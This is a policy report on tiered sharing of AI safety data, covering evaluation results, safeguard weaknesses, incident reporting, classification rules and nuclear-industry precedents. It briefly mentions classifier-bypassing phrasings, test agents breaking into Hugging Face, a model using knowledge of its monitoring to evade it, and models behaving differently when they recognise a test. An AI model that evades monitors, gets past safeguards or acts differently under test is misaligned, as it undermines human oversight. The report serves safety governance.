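# Tiered information sharing for sensitive AI safety data

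## What AI safety data is and why it is shared in tiers

AI safety data is information that bears on whether an AI system could cause serious harm. It includes results of tests for dangerous abilities, details of safeguards, incident records, intelligence about people who misuse models, and risk assessments. Most of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and most of it comes from the few companies that build them. Governments, outside researchers, rival developers and the operators of hospitals or power grids need parts of it to protect themselves or check the companies' claims. Some of the same information would help an attacker, so a tiered regime divides the data into tiers, each with its own permitted recipients and uses and its own handling rules.

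### The kinds of data and who holds them

Evaluation results come from tests of what a model can do. In an uplift study, for example, testers give novice hackers unrestricted access to a model, set them a challenge and measure how much the model helps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers and evaluators already run such studies. Safeguard details describe a model's defences and their weak spots, such as a wording that gets a forbidden request past the classifier, the filter that screens what users ask and what the model answers.

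An incident record describes what happened when something went wrong, such as when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Threat intelligence is information about adversaries, such as the methods and network addresses of a group trying to steal a model. A risk assessment draws on the other kinds of data to reach a judgement. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) describes one from Anthropic's 2024 policy, a "Capability Report" that stated that a model was still far enough from the company's danger thresholds and gave the test procedures and results behind that conclusion.

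Developers hold nearly all of this data first, so *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. Outside evaluators have their own test logs and whatever the developer gives them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says this can include information about training data, the configuration in which the model will run, the developer's internal test results, and details of its safeguards. In practice, evaluators often get little of this information and little time to test. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Governments have the results of their own tests and whatever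 their security agencies know about hostile groups. The victim of an intrusion may hold the only traces it left.

### Three demands that conflict

The first demand is to keep hazardous detail away from attackers and rival states. Specialists call the problem an information hazard, meaning harm that true information can do when it reaches someone able to misuse it. The UK government's October 2023 guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, roughly distinguishes summary results of dangerous-capability tests, which may be good to publish, from detailed techniques for eliciting those capabilities, which may be harmful to publish. Even a summary carries some risk, since learning that a model has a dangerous capability may encourage others to pursue it, and details of how a developer built the model make it easier to build a similar one.

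Trade secrets are a separate concern, and they leak in less obvious ways. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who can see a model's log-probabilities (the scores it gives to each possible next word) may be able to work out its size and architecture. An evaluator who reviews several companies can also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Developers often cite security and commercial confidentiality together when they withhold information, but the two concerns rule out different recipients. It can make sense to tell a rival developer about an attack that works on everybody's models, but not about a training method. A badly secured government office would be a poor recipient for details of the attack and a more reasonable one for the training method.

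Both must be weighed against the need for enough people to see the evidence, check it and act on it. Charnock and colleagues expect wider access to reduce false negatives, where tests miss a dangerous ability, and to make it harder for developers to disclose only their favourable runs. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal addressed to a large machine-learning conference, would not allow evidence in the most restricted tier to support a claim that a model is "below threshold" or that its safeguards are adequate.

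These demands conflict less than they first seem to, because the detail an attacker wants is often not the detail a checker wants. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) bases its four levels of disclosure on this point, separating openness about evidence from openness about capabilities. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report similarly observed that the structure of a risk model, meaning which steps lead to harm, is often more useful to others and less sensitive than the exact numbers in it.

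But some of the conflict is real. An outsider who wants to rerun a dangerous-capability test needs the elicitation technique, which is the hazardous part. Unless the company shares it with someone outside, nobody can independently check the result.

### One report, published or locked away

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a model before release and writes a short report. With the safeguards off, the model at first broke into a simulated company network in only 1 of 20 attempts. After the testers found a particular way to split the task into steps, which the report describes in full, it succeeded in 6 of 20. With the safeguards on, one odd phrasing got the same request past the classifier in 3 of 50 tries. The testers trace the model's skill to a set of training exercises that no competitor has. They had four days for testing and suspect that the true success rate is higher than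 6 in 20.

If the developer publishes all of this, anyone can copy the step-by-step method and the phrasing before the developer fixes the classifier, and competitors learn about the training exercises. If it publishes nothing, it can announce that the model is safe to release, and nobody else has the information to dispute this. Network operators get no warning, and other developers, whose classifiers may have the same flaw, don't learn about the phrasing. Readers also lose the remark about the four days, which is probably the most useful sentence in the report for deciding how far to trust the result and is of little use to an attacker.

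Sharing different parts of the report with different groups avoids most of the problems. The public can see the 6 in 20 figure, the four days and the testers' doubt. A government testing body can see the full report so it can repeat the work. Other developers get the phrasing but nothing about training, and network operators get a description of the attack pattern to watch for.

Even then, some risk remains, because attackers can use the published score to choose which model to try, and competitors may respond to it by hurrying. Pistillo and Stix take the worry about a race seriously and think a neutral body that handles results in confidence would ease it considerably. That works for the confidential tiers but doesn't help with a score that is already public.

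A developer that decides which findings are too hazardous to share widely has an obvious motive to include unfavourable ones. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a rule meant to prevent this, under which the developer gets a limited time to correct factual errors and ask for redactions, while the evaluator keeps editorial control. The rule resembles a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which would let a company remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" can be interpreted broadly, so someone other than the developer needs to apply the rule. Under the NeurIPS proposal, a confidential panel would do this and could move material into a more open tier.

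### Sharing, reporting and response

The invented report describes a danger but no actual harm. If a criminal later used the phrasing to break into a real company, different people would need different information, and they would need it sooner. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, separates three activities that policy debates often treat as one. The comparison below follows that brief.

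| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing, ahead of any particular event | After an incident, within a defined period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | One way, typically from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
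| Actors | Industry, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Sharing is usually voluntary and depends on trust. The Forum's members have had a voluntary agreement since March 2025. Reporting is usually legally required, though a company may also report by choice. Response means stopping the damage. The affected developer normally leads it, and outside specialists or government agencies join in serious cases.

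The Forum warns that confusing these activities does harm in three ways. If joining a sharing group brings new reporting duties, a company will share less in the group. If a report is due before the company has found the root cause, the report will be on time but unreliable. And a legal duty to report does not give the recipients the capacity to act on the reports.

All of that is plausible, but the Forum's position on near misses, events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without becoming one, is more open to dispute. The Forum argues that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better than formal reporting, because broad reporting duties would make serious signals hard to spot. In a 2023 guide, the UK government asked companies to report near misses to the authorities as well as incidents. The Forum represents the companies that would have to file the reports,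 and a voluntary channel works only as long as they choose to use it. Still, minor reports could easily overwhelm an authority with few staff.

### What the Seoul commitments left open

The British guide of 2023 already outlined a tiered scheme in which government authorities would receive complete information, other AI companies would receive a more limited version, independent third parties would receive specific items that help with an evaluation or audit, and the public would receive a general version. According to a UK government policy paper, governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November planned to share their evaluation results with other countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so safely.

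Companies adopted the idea in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, and the UK government had added more names by February 2025. The policy archive AGORA reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under the seventh commitment, signatories publish how they carry out the others unless doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share what they cannot publish with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate".

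All three demands are in that commitment, and the companies weigh them against each other. The text defines "home government" as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters, but it doesn't define "trusted actor". A government whose hospitals use a foreign model therefore has no clear claim to any information. Pistillo and Stix found that the commitment also underspecifies what to share, when, with whom, and how the recipient should protect it. They reviewed other voluntary codes of the time and found none that required companies to share information on dangerous capabilities before deployment. The timing of disclosure varied in practice. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but didn't publish its system card, which reports the safety tests, until 8 August. That September, it released o1-preview and its system card on the same day.

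Later company policies did not close the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer as saying it would "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" if a model posed a serious unmitigated risk, and notes that the developer decides what to share.

The Trump administration has since cancelled earlier requirements for developers to share safety test results with the US government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary and 308 words long. It provides for internal controls and outside assessments, but the reports go to a committee of the company's own board, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026).

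Sharing information with a government body does not guarantee that any of it reaches the public. CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced AI, has stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Its staff have also been asked to report informally to a White House office. "Trusted" therefore needs a testable definition. A workable definition of a trusted recipient is a person or body allowed to receive non-public information because of its mandate, competence, security and freedom from conflicts of interest, though few candidates do well on all four.

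### The decisions, in order

Someone designing a regime has to settle roughly the following, and the order matters because each answer limits the next.

1. Sort the information by what its release could do, piece by piece. The invented report above needed at least four different answers.
2. Choose the recipients for each tier according to what they could do with the information and whether they can protect it.
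3. Fix the handling rules: how far a recipient may pass the information on, and for what purposes it may use it.
4. Define the warning signs that developers must report before any harm occurs, in terms that two companies would apply in the same way.
5. Set the triggers and deadlines for reporting incidents and near misses, and give the receiving body the staff to act on what arrives.
6. Protect those who report, and limit the secrecy. The participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop asked what would shield a developer that discloses a risk before it has a fix. The matching question is who can overrule a developer or an agency that withholds too much.
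7. Decide how academic researchers, smaller developers and other governments get in. The workshop participants expected wider participation to make a regime more legitimate, and also to make agreement harder to reach.

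## Sorting information by what its release could do

As the invented hacking report showed, a grader has to sort individual items rather than whole documents. An item can be as small as one success rate or one sentence about a weak spot in a filter.

### Four scores for each item

Four questions cover most of what a grader needs to know about an item, and each should get its own written answer.

1. Misuse: how much would the item help someone who wants to do harm, compared with what that person can already find?
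2. Commercial harm: what would a competitor gain from it?
3. Harm to others: would release hurt the victim of an intrusion, expose a user whose conversations appear in the logs, or warn a suspect in an open investigation?
4. Value: for each possible reader, what could that reader decide or fix with the item that they could not without it?

A high misuse score limits who can have the item at all, while a high commercial score rules out only competitors. The harm that release could do to others often fades, for instance when the police close a case. Recipients who can do nothing with a hazardous item shouldn't get it, so the value score narrows the list further.

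In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) distinguish risks to security, intellectual property and reputation from disclosing information about models that developers use inside their own companies, for example to write code or generate training data. A description of the system that monitors an internal model could help an intruder, or the model itself, to evade it. The share of a company's computing power that goes to internal models reveals its research strategy to competitors. An admission that people review few of the changes to the training pipeline mostly attracts unwelcome scrutiny. If the company marks all three "sensitive", an outsider can't tell the embarrassing item from the dangerous one. If each risk had its own score, the company would have to claim in writing that the admission helps attackers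 before it could withhold it on security grounds, and a reviewer could ask how.

Sorting schemes should not score embarrassment as a separate harm. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets US rules for official secrets, forbids officials from classifying information to hide violations of law, prevent embarrassment to a person or organisation, or restrain competition.

Even careful schemes combine different reasons for withholding information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, classifies certain training data as private because of misuse risks, proprietary concerns and "attention hazards" (the danger that publicity draws people to a harmful idea). A developer worried only about competitors could use the same entry to refuse an academic evaluator access to the data.

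### Four schemes proposed for AI

None of the main proposals for AI uses all four scores, but each has something worth taking.

| Scheme | Applies to | Levels | Who assigns the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Epistemic Norms* | Safety research | Public; public with redactions; controlled access; delayed release | A review committee, which signs its decision |
| NeurIPS proposal | Conference papers with claims about frontier safety | Public; controlled; restricted | The paper's authors, subject to review |
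| Charnock and colleagues | Models in use inside a developer | Public summary; confidential report to regulators or trusted evaluators | The developer, for now |
| Frontier Model Forum | Biological evaluations | Public; trusted networks; private | The evaluation team, using general guidelines |

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* describes four levels of release. The first is full public release of code, data and aggregate results. At the second, researchers publish the same material with dangerous prompts or attack details redacted, and log the reason. Under controlled access, vetted outsiders see the sensitive parts so they can repeat or attack the work. Under delayed release, researchers announce that the material exists, explain why they are withholding it, and publish it when the risk has fallen. This last level concerns timing, and an item can be with vetted testers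 today and public next year, so it is simpler to record each item's recipients and release date separately.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* is the only one of the four proposals that gives a claim less weight when its evidence is kept secret. A public claim gets full evidential weight if others can rerun the test. A controlled claim gets strong but qualified weight after a confidential panel has seen the material and published a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether it supports the claim. If nobody outside may check the evidence, the claim can stay in the paper only as context. In an invented example, a developer claims that its model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 restricted test prompts. The panel accepts the claim and publishes three caveats so that the public can judge how far to trust the result without seeing the prompts: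 the automated judge disagreed with most human judges on about 8% of a sample, the testers did not let the model work as an agent, and nobody checked whether the model behaved differently because it recognised a test.

This would be slow to apply widely. The pilot would take at most five papers a cycle, at 200 to 300 hours of panel time, and a company that dislikes the terms can publish on its own website. The rule would also cause a problem in a warning system because, as written, it denies full weight to secret evidence whether that evidence shows that a model *has* crossed a threshold or that it hasn't. That is reasonable for a conference, but a government deciding whether to act would be discounting the warnings most likely to rest on evidence too dangerous to show.

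The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim. When a model has crossed a threshold, the brief accepts that researchers may publish only the overall risk level. A sharing regime could adopt a rule that evidence no outsider has checked can be used to raise concerns about a model but not to dismiss them.

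Charnock and colleagues suggest a separate remedy for each kind of risk. A developer can tell auditors immediately which model family an internal model belongs to, and publish that after a short delay. It can give computing figures in normalised form. It can send details of monitoring systems through the secure channels that auditors already use, and describe its alignment training (the training meant to shape how the model behaves) more openly, because such descriptions rarely reveal a specific weakness. They can't remove the risk to reputation, since a regulator may find the developer's practices poor. They propose a new report after every significant change in how the developer uses its models, or every 90 days if that comes sooner.

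Charnock and colleagues leave developers to decide what goes in the public version until the risks are clearer, and they acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify a report about models they can't access. As a partial answer, they point to a joint risk report for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an independent testing organisation, access to their most capable internal models.

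The schemes also differ on how to handle doubtful cases. The Forum's brief allows wider sharing only with high confidence that it will do no harm. The NeurIPS proposal makes public release the default. US secrecy rules also favor openness. Officials should not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to do so, and should choose the lower level if the doubt is about the level. The Forum's caution seems right for biological methods, since nobody can take back a published method, whereas a grader can always relax a restriction later. That caution is much harder to justify for staffing levels, test hours or the number of people with access to a model.

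### Official secrecy grades and private companies

The 2009 White House order has three grades, based on the damage to national security that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The classifying official must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must also fall within a listed category, and several could fit AI safety data: scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure, and weapons of mass destruction.

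Ownership is the condition that matters most for AI companies. An official can classify information only if the US government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. If a developer tests its own model at its own expense, the government can't classify the results under this order, however alarming they are. Officials can classify the results if the developer runs the same test under a government contract, or if a government body runs it. A contractor, licensee or grant holder who believes a finding needs classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. Nuclear weapons data has a separate legal category, Restricted Data.

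A report that a company hands over voluntarily is the harder case. The answer depends on whether the information has come under government control, which the company would be wise to settle in the agreement before it sends anything.

A US order of June 2026 makes some AI test results classified from the start. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, and to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Developers can choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, but they have no guarantee of seeing the results. Classification also excludes most academics and foreign governments, so it is much better suited to findings that draw on intelligence about a real adversary than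 to ordinary test scores.

Controlled unclassified information ranks below the classified grades. The National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* defines it as information that the government creates or possesses, or that others create or possess on its behalf, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. The definition excludes information that a private body keeps in its own systems, unless it came from an agency or was made for one. The label can therefore cover a government office's copy of a company's safety report but not the company's original.

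The programme replaced more than 100 different markings used across the executive branch, some of which restricted sharing for no good reason, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*. AI companies will probably encounter the rules mainly through federal contracts. Under guidance of September 2026, every contract that requires access to CUI must specify how the main contractor should mark and safeguard it, according to Clark Hill's *New ISOO Guidance Requires Clearer Contract Direction on CUI* (2026). Regulators have also proposed extending safeguarding and incident-reporting duties to virtually all federal contractors, while the Department of War has suspended the next phase of outside certification for defence contractors, according to McDermott's *FAR Council speeds up CUI Rules while DoW slows down* (2026). More companies may therefore soon have to protect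 the information, with less outside checking. Companies that share information among themselves instead use voluntary labels, such as cybersecurity's Traffic Light Protocol.

### One biological evaluation, field by field

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model helps untrained people with laboratory work. It recruits 80 of them, gives the model to half and a web search engine to the rest, and scores their answers to routine troubleshooting questions. It also runs a public benchmark and asks specialists to attack the safeguards. It concludes that the model is below its danger threshold. The split below applies the Frontier Model Forum's three tiers to this invented study.

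| Field | Public | Trusted networks | Most restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the model help novices solve routine laboratory problems? | The branch of biology | Nothing more |
| Model tested | Named, if the results give attackers nothing useful or the model is already public | Named | Exact version |
| Participants | 80 adults with no laboratory training | Recruitment and screening | Nothing more |
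| Threat model | Misuse by a novice | The steps from question to harm | Full detail for the most severe scenario |
| Methods | Controlled trial, full benchmark method, one harmless sample question | Full protocol and scoring guide | The private question set |
| Extra tuning and tools | About 90 hours of work; tools allowed | Which tools, and how testers set them up | Data used for fine-tuning |
| Results | 31% correct with the model, 24% with web search; overall risk level | Scores by type of task | The tasks where the model helped most |
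| Safeguard weakness | Nothing until the developer repairs it | One kind of request gets through, with no model or method named | The wording, the model and the logs |
| Limitations | Small sample; the difference may be chance | The effect on the risk estimate | Nothing more |

The participants' names appear in no version, because no reader needs them.

The developer can draft this table before the study but can't finish it until the results are in, because the Forum marks 8 of its 18 kinds of information as dependent on the results. If the novices with the model had scored 75%, the breakdown by task would have been much more hazardous to release, and the public version might have shrunk to little more than the risk level. Since the developer is instead offering a reassurance, there is a strong case for showing the private question set to an independent panel. Otherwise, the claim would count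 only as context under the NeurIPS rule.

The row on tuning and tools is the most contested. The Forum notes that many experts want these details made public, because a test with weak tuning can make a dangerous model look safe. It found too little agreement to recommend that, and instead suggests publishing the hours spent and general principles such as the use of tools. This is a decent compromise, since the 90 hours give readers some idea of how hard the testers tried.

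The safeguard row is less satisfactory. The Forum would give the working method only to those who need it for a decision, such as the developer, the deployer, the evaluator and national security bodies. Other developers would learn that some model has a weakness of this kind but not how to reproduce it. If their models may share the weakness, the fourth score is a reason to send them the wording too, through a channel that can protect it, as in the hacking example.

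Recipients in the trusted column need not all get the same information either. Some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe favoured giving different threat models to different bodies, according to their security clearance and legal mandate. A public health agency could get the biological steps, while a company that screens laboratory orders could get only the step it can interrupt.

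### Over-grading, under-grading and combination

Officials are more tempted to grade information too high than too low, because releasing a harmful item may end their careers, while they rarely hear about restricting a harmless one. Restrictions also spread when people reuse classified material. Under the 2009 White House order, anyone who summarises such material must carry its markings forward, and a document with several classified sources stays classified for the longest period that applies to any of them. The order partly limits this by requiring officials to mark which portions of a document are classified. They should also move a small classified part into a separate addendum where practicable, so that the rest can circulate. AI developers could adopt both practices with little effort.

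Under-grading happens when a grader judges an item by its label. A "sample question" sounds harmless but may not be if it names a particular virus, so the Frontier Model Forum advises redacting such details. The Forum also warns that safety research can unexpectedly reveal an exploitable weakness, so a plan to publish needs another review after the results are in. Authors may also choose the wrong grade on purpose. The NeurIPS proposal covers both deliberate over-grading and under-grading, and sets escalating penalties: a request for revision, then a weaker rating for the claim, and rejection for authors who demanded confidential review without a good-faith reason.

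Harm from combining releases is harder to catch, because each grading decision can be correct by itself. In the invented study, the public version names the model and mentions tools. A conference talk might later name the tools, and next year's report might show that scores on one type of task jumped when testers switched them on. An attacker could then learn from the three releases which model and tools to use, and for which type of task. Recipients of different confidential versions could pool them with the same effect.

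The White House order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items only if it reveals an additional association that meets the normal standard and that the separate items do not reveal. The second condition stops officials from withholding information merely because it might combine with something else. To apply such a test, someone has to keep a register of what has already been released, including what each trusted recipient received, and check new releases against it. AI systems present a similar difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that joining AI agents to biological tools may create abilities that tests of either one alone would miss. A grader who reads separate reports on an agent and a tool could also miss those abilities.

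### Who reviews a grade, and when it expires

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* has the most complete review procedure among the AI proposals. Each proposed restriction goes to a committee that includes at least the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert in the field. The members sign a form that states who could misuse the item and how, the likelihood and severity of that misuse, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, the level they chose, and the next review date. If any part is missing, they have a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log lists the kinds of material withheld, the level, the review date and the signatories. Anyone who objects can trigger a second review by a committee with at least half new members.

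Giving the lead researcher a vote is a weakness, since that person has the most to gain from hiding a bad result. For the most restricted AI safety data, it would be better to let the researcher give evidence without voting. In companies, the internal safety team can sometimes take the outside expert's place, but any claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk still needs a named external reviewer.

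An official who classifies information under the 2009 order must set a date or event for its release. If no earlier one is possible, the date is normally 10 years away and can be up to 25. Nothing may stay classified indefinitely, although key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction are exempt from the usual limits. Ten years is several times longer than most AI models last. The Frontier Model Forum suggests sharing a model vulnerability more widely once the developer has patched it, or after a preset time such as 12 months. An event such as the patch, the model's public launch or the end of an investigation is usually a better trigger than a date, but a date is still a useful backstop in case the patch never comes.

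The grader should decide separately how long to restrict a method for getting past a particular filter and any hazardous biological information the model produced in the test. The method loses most of its value when the filter changes, but the biological information stays hazardous.

Rights of review can also fail in practice. People with authorised access to classified US information may challenge its status, with protection from retribution, and can appeal to an interagency panel that only the President can overrule. The panel also hears requests from the public. ISOO, the office that oversees classification, reported in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026. More than half had reached the panel because an agency missed a deadline for its own decision.

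An AI regime could attach a consequence to a missed review. If nobody renews a restriction by its review date, an item kept back for commercial reasons would become public, and a safeguard detail would move from the most restricted tier to the trusted one. Material that could help someone cause mass casualties should not move by default. Its overdue review should go to a second body with its own deadline, and the public log should show that the review is late.

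## Secrecy and shared operating experience in the nuclear industry

Nuclear weapons data is secret even if a private citizen works it out alone, and the 2009 White House order's limits on classifying private information do not apply to it. Nuclear power stations follow almost the opposite practice. Their operators phone the regulator within hours of a serious fault, the regulator publishes most of the reports, and the operators share further details with each other in confidence. A proposal to treat AI "like nuclear" could mean either system, and the two would often require opposite treatment of the same test result.

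### Weapons data that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 calls this weapons data Restricted Data. *Restricted Data*, from the US Department of Energy (DOE), defines the term as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is restricted as soon as it exists, whoever produced it and even if no official has examined it, and it stays restricted until the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born classified".

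Read literally, the definition of Restricted Data covers how every power reactor works, but the government declassified most civil reactor technology in the 1950s so that companies could build plants. The criminal offence covers only disclosures made with reason to believe that the data will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

The House of Representatives later looked at the principle more widely in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), which covered Restricted Data, secret inventions and public research on cryptography.

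### The Progressive case

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, wrote an article in early 1979 explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. On 27 February, an editor at *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin, sent it to DOE and asked officials to check its accuracy. They replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

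In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Warren (1979) issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March against the publication of Morland's article. He knew of no earlier order of this kind against a publication. The magazine argued that anyone diligent could find the same facts in public sources. The government answered that public facts can become secret when combined, and that some of Morland's material had never been published. Warren found that the article contained vital non-public concepts. He added that even where the facts were public, Morland had needed skill to recognise the relevant ones.

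Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry and many scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized nation avoid some dead ends. He also saw no plausible reason the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. Of the four scores above, his reasoning would give the article a substantial score for misuse and a low one for value to the reader.

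Warren's deciding argument was what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the magazine, someone could later correct the mistake, but if he wrongly allowed publication, the result might be thermonuclear war. But this argument would justify almost any restriction if the imagined harm were large enough. A fair decision also needs a good estimate of how much publication would add to the danger, and Warren had only the statements of rival experts. He rejected a suggestion to appoint a panel of expert witnesses because he thought it would merely produce more opinions.

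He offered the parties mediation by a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives, and a lawyer or retired judge. All five would have security clearance, and they would report on the disputed passages in 10 days. The parties did not agree. An AI regime could use a similar panel to settle disputes over redactions, provided the panel is set up before the first dispute.

The injunction did not keep the information secret for long. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, records that the magazine asked Warren to reconsider, arguing that the key concepts were already public. He refused. Other newspapers then published the information, the government gave up, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No appeals court decided whether the government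 can classify ideas that a private person develops without access to secrets.

The lawsuit itself also disclosed information that would have been useful to a foreign weapons designer, because Warren's published findings described the article as more comprehensive and accurate than anything in print. AI developers face a similar problem when they demand that a researcher take down a description of an attack, because the demand suggests that the attack works.

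### The warning from Davis-Besse

The nuclear industry's best-known failure to share a warning, which did not involve official secrecy, began with an incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio on 24 September 1977. The plant was running at about 9% power when it lost the normal flow of water to its steam generators. A relief valve opened to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. Because of a misleading gauge reading, the operators thought the reactor had plenty of water and shut off the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes they noticed the open valve and closed a second valve behind it. The reactor suffered no serious damage.

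An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that had designed the reactor, investigated the event and proposed new instructions for all its customers. In February 1978 his colleague Bert Dunn warned in an internal memo that the same mistake at full power could well have uncovered the reactor core and damaged the fuel. The department that dealt with customers worried that the new instructions might cause a different problem. Its questions went unanswered for months, and the company did not send out the instructions.

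Others also understood part of the problem. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had independently worked out that a small leak could mislead operators in this way, and his analysis reached Babcock & Wilcox in 1978. James Creswell, an inspector at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), pursued the problems at Davis-Besse for months before taking his concerns to two of the commissioners on 22 March 1979.

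Six days later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, which was running at nearly full power. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the water level, as the operators in Ohio had, and cut back the emergency cooling. Nobody closed off the leak for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the accident destroyed the reactor.

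A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny described Dunn's warning in its report that October. The report called for systematic analysis of operating experience from every plant and a network to get the results quickly to the people affected. The operators at Three Mile Island were entitled to know about Davis-Besse, but nobody was responsible for telling them. The people who understood the danger needed approval from others to send instructions to another plant, and those others didn't treat it as urgent.

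### The reporting layers built since 1979

The industry and its regulators now use several channels, which differ mainly in speed and in who can read the reports.

| Channel | What it carries | Who can read it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event notification to the NRC | First facts about an emergency or serious fault | Public, with exceptions for security | Within 1, 4 or 8 hours |
| Licensee event report | Written account with causes and repairs | Public | Within 60 days |
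| INPO and WANO | Plant reviews and operating experience | Mostly member companies | Continuous; reviews every few years |
| International Reporting System | Events with lessons for other countries | Participating regulators and others they approve; public summaries | After analysis, often months later |
| INES | One severity rating, from 0 to 7 | Public | Soon after a serious event, with later revisions |

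*Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the US deadlines. An operator that declares an emergency must notify the NRC within one hour. It has four hours if the plant's own safety limits force it to begin a shutdown, or if it plans a news release about a matter of public health and safety. It has eight hours to report several other kinds of events, including conditions that seriously degrade the plant's safety barriers and faults that could have stopped a safety system from doing its job, even if nobody was hurt. To keep the number of calls manageable, the rule exempts a single broken component from this last requirement if a working backup in the same system was available.

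The operator's first phone call need not explain the cause of the event. While the event continues, the operator must report any worsening, the results of its checks, and any plant behaviour it does not understand. The written report follows within 60 days. Separating the first call from the written report largely addresses the Frontier Model Forum's worry that early deadlines produce unreliable reports.

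The NRC says it requires immediate calls because it may need to act at once to protect the public, or may need accurate information to respond to public concern. *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) lengthened some deadlines to match how soon the NRC could use the information, and based the requirements more closely on risk. A newer set of reactor rules in the Code of Federal Regulations keeps the three deadlines but lets operators submit some of the less urgent reports by other methods.

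Fast notifications seem to matter less for learning. When the NRC considered a request to abolish immediate calls for events short of an emergency, industry commenters said they would not miss them, according to *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021). Several said they learned mainly from the later written reports, the NRC's inspection reports and general notices, and INPO's database. Abolishing the calls would also have saved these commenters work, but their answer is plausible because a first phone call rarely contains much that another plant can use.

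US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. It receives reports, judges their importance and passes them to those who can act on them. For the most serious lessons, it issues recommendations and later checks whether each plant has carried them out. Such checks would have mattered in 1978, when even a well-written letter might have been ignored. INPO also sends teams, including staff from other companies, to review each plant about every two years. The company's executives see the report and the plant's grade, but the public does not. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, peer review was extended worldwide by the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which operators founded in 1989.

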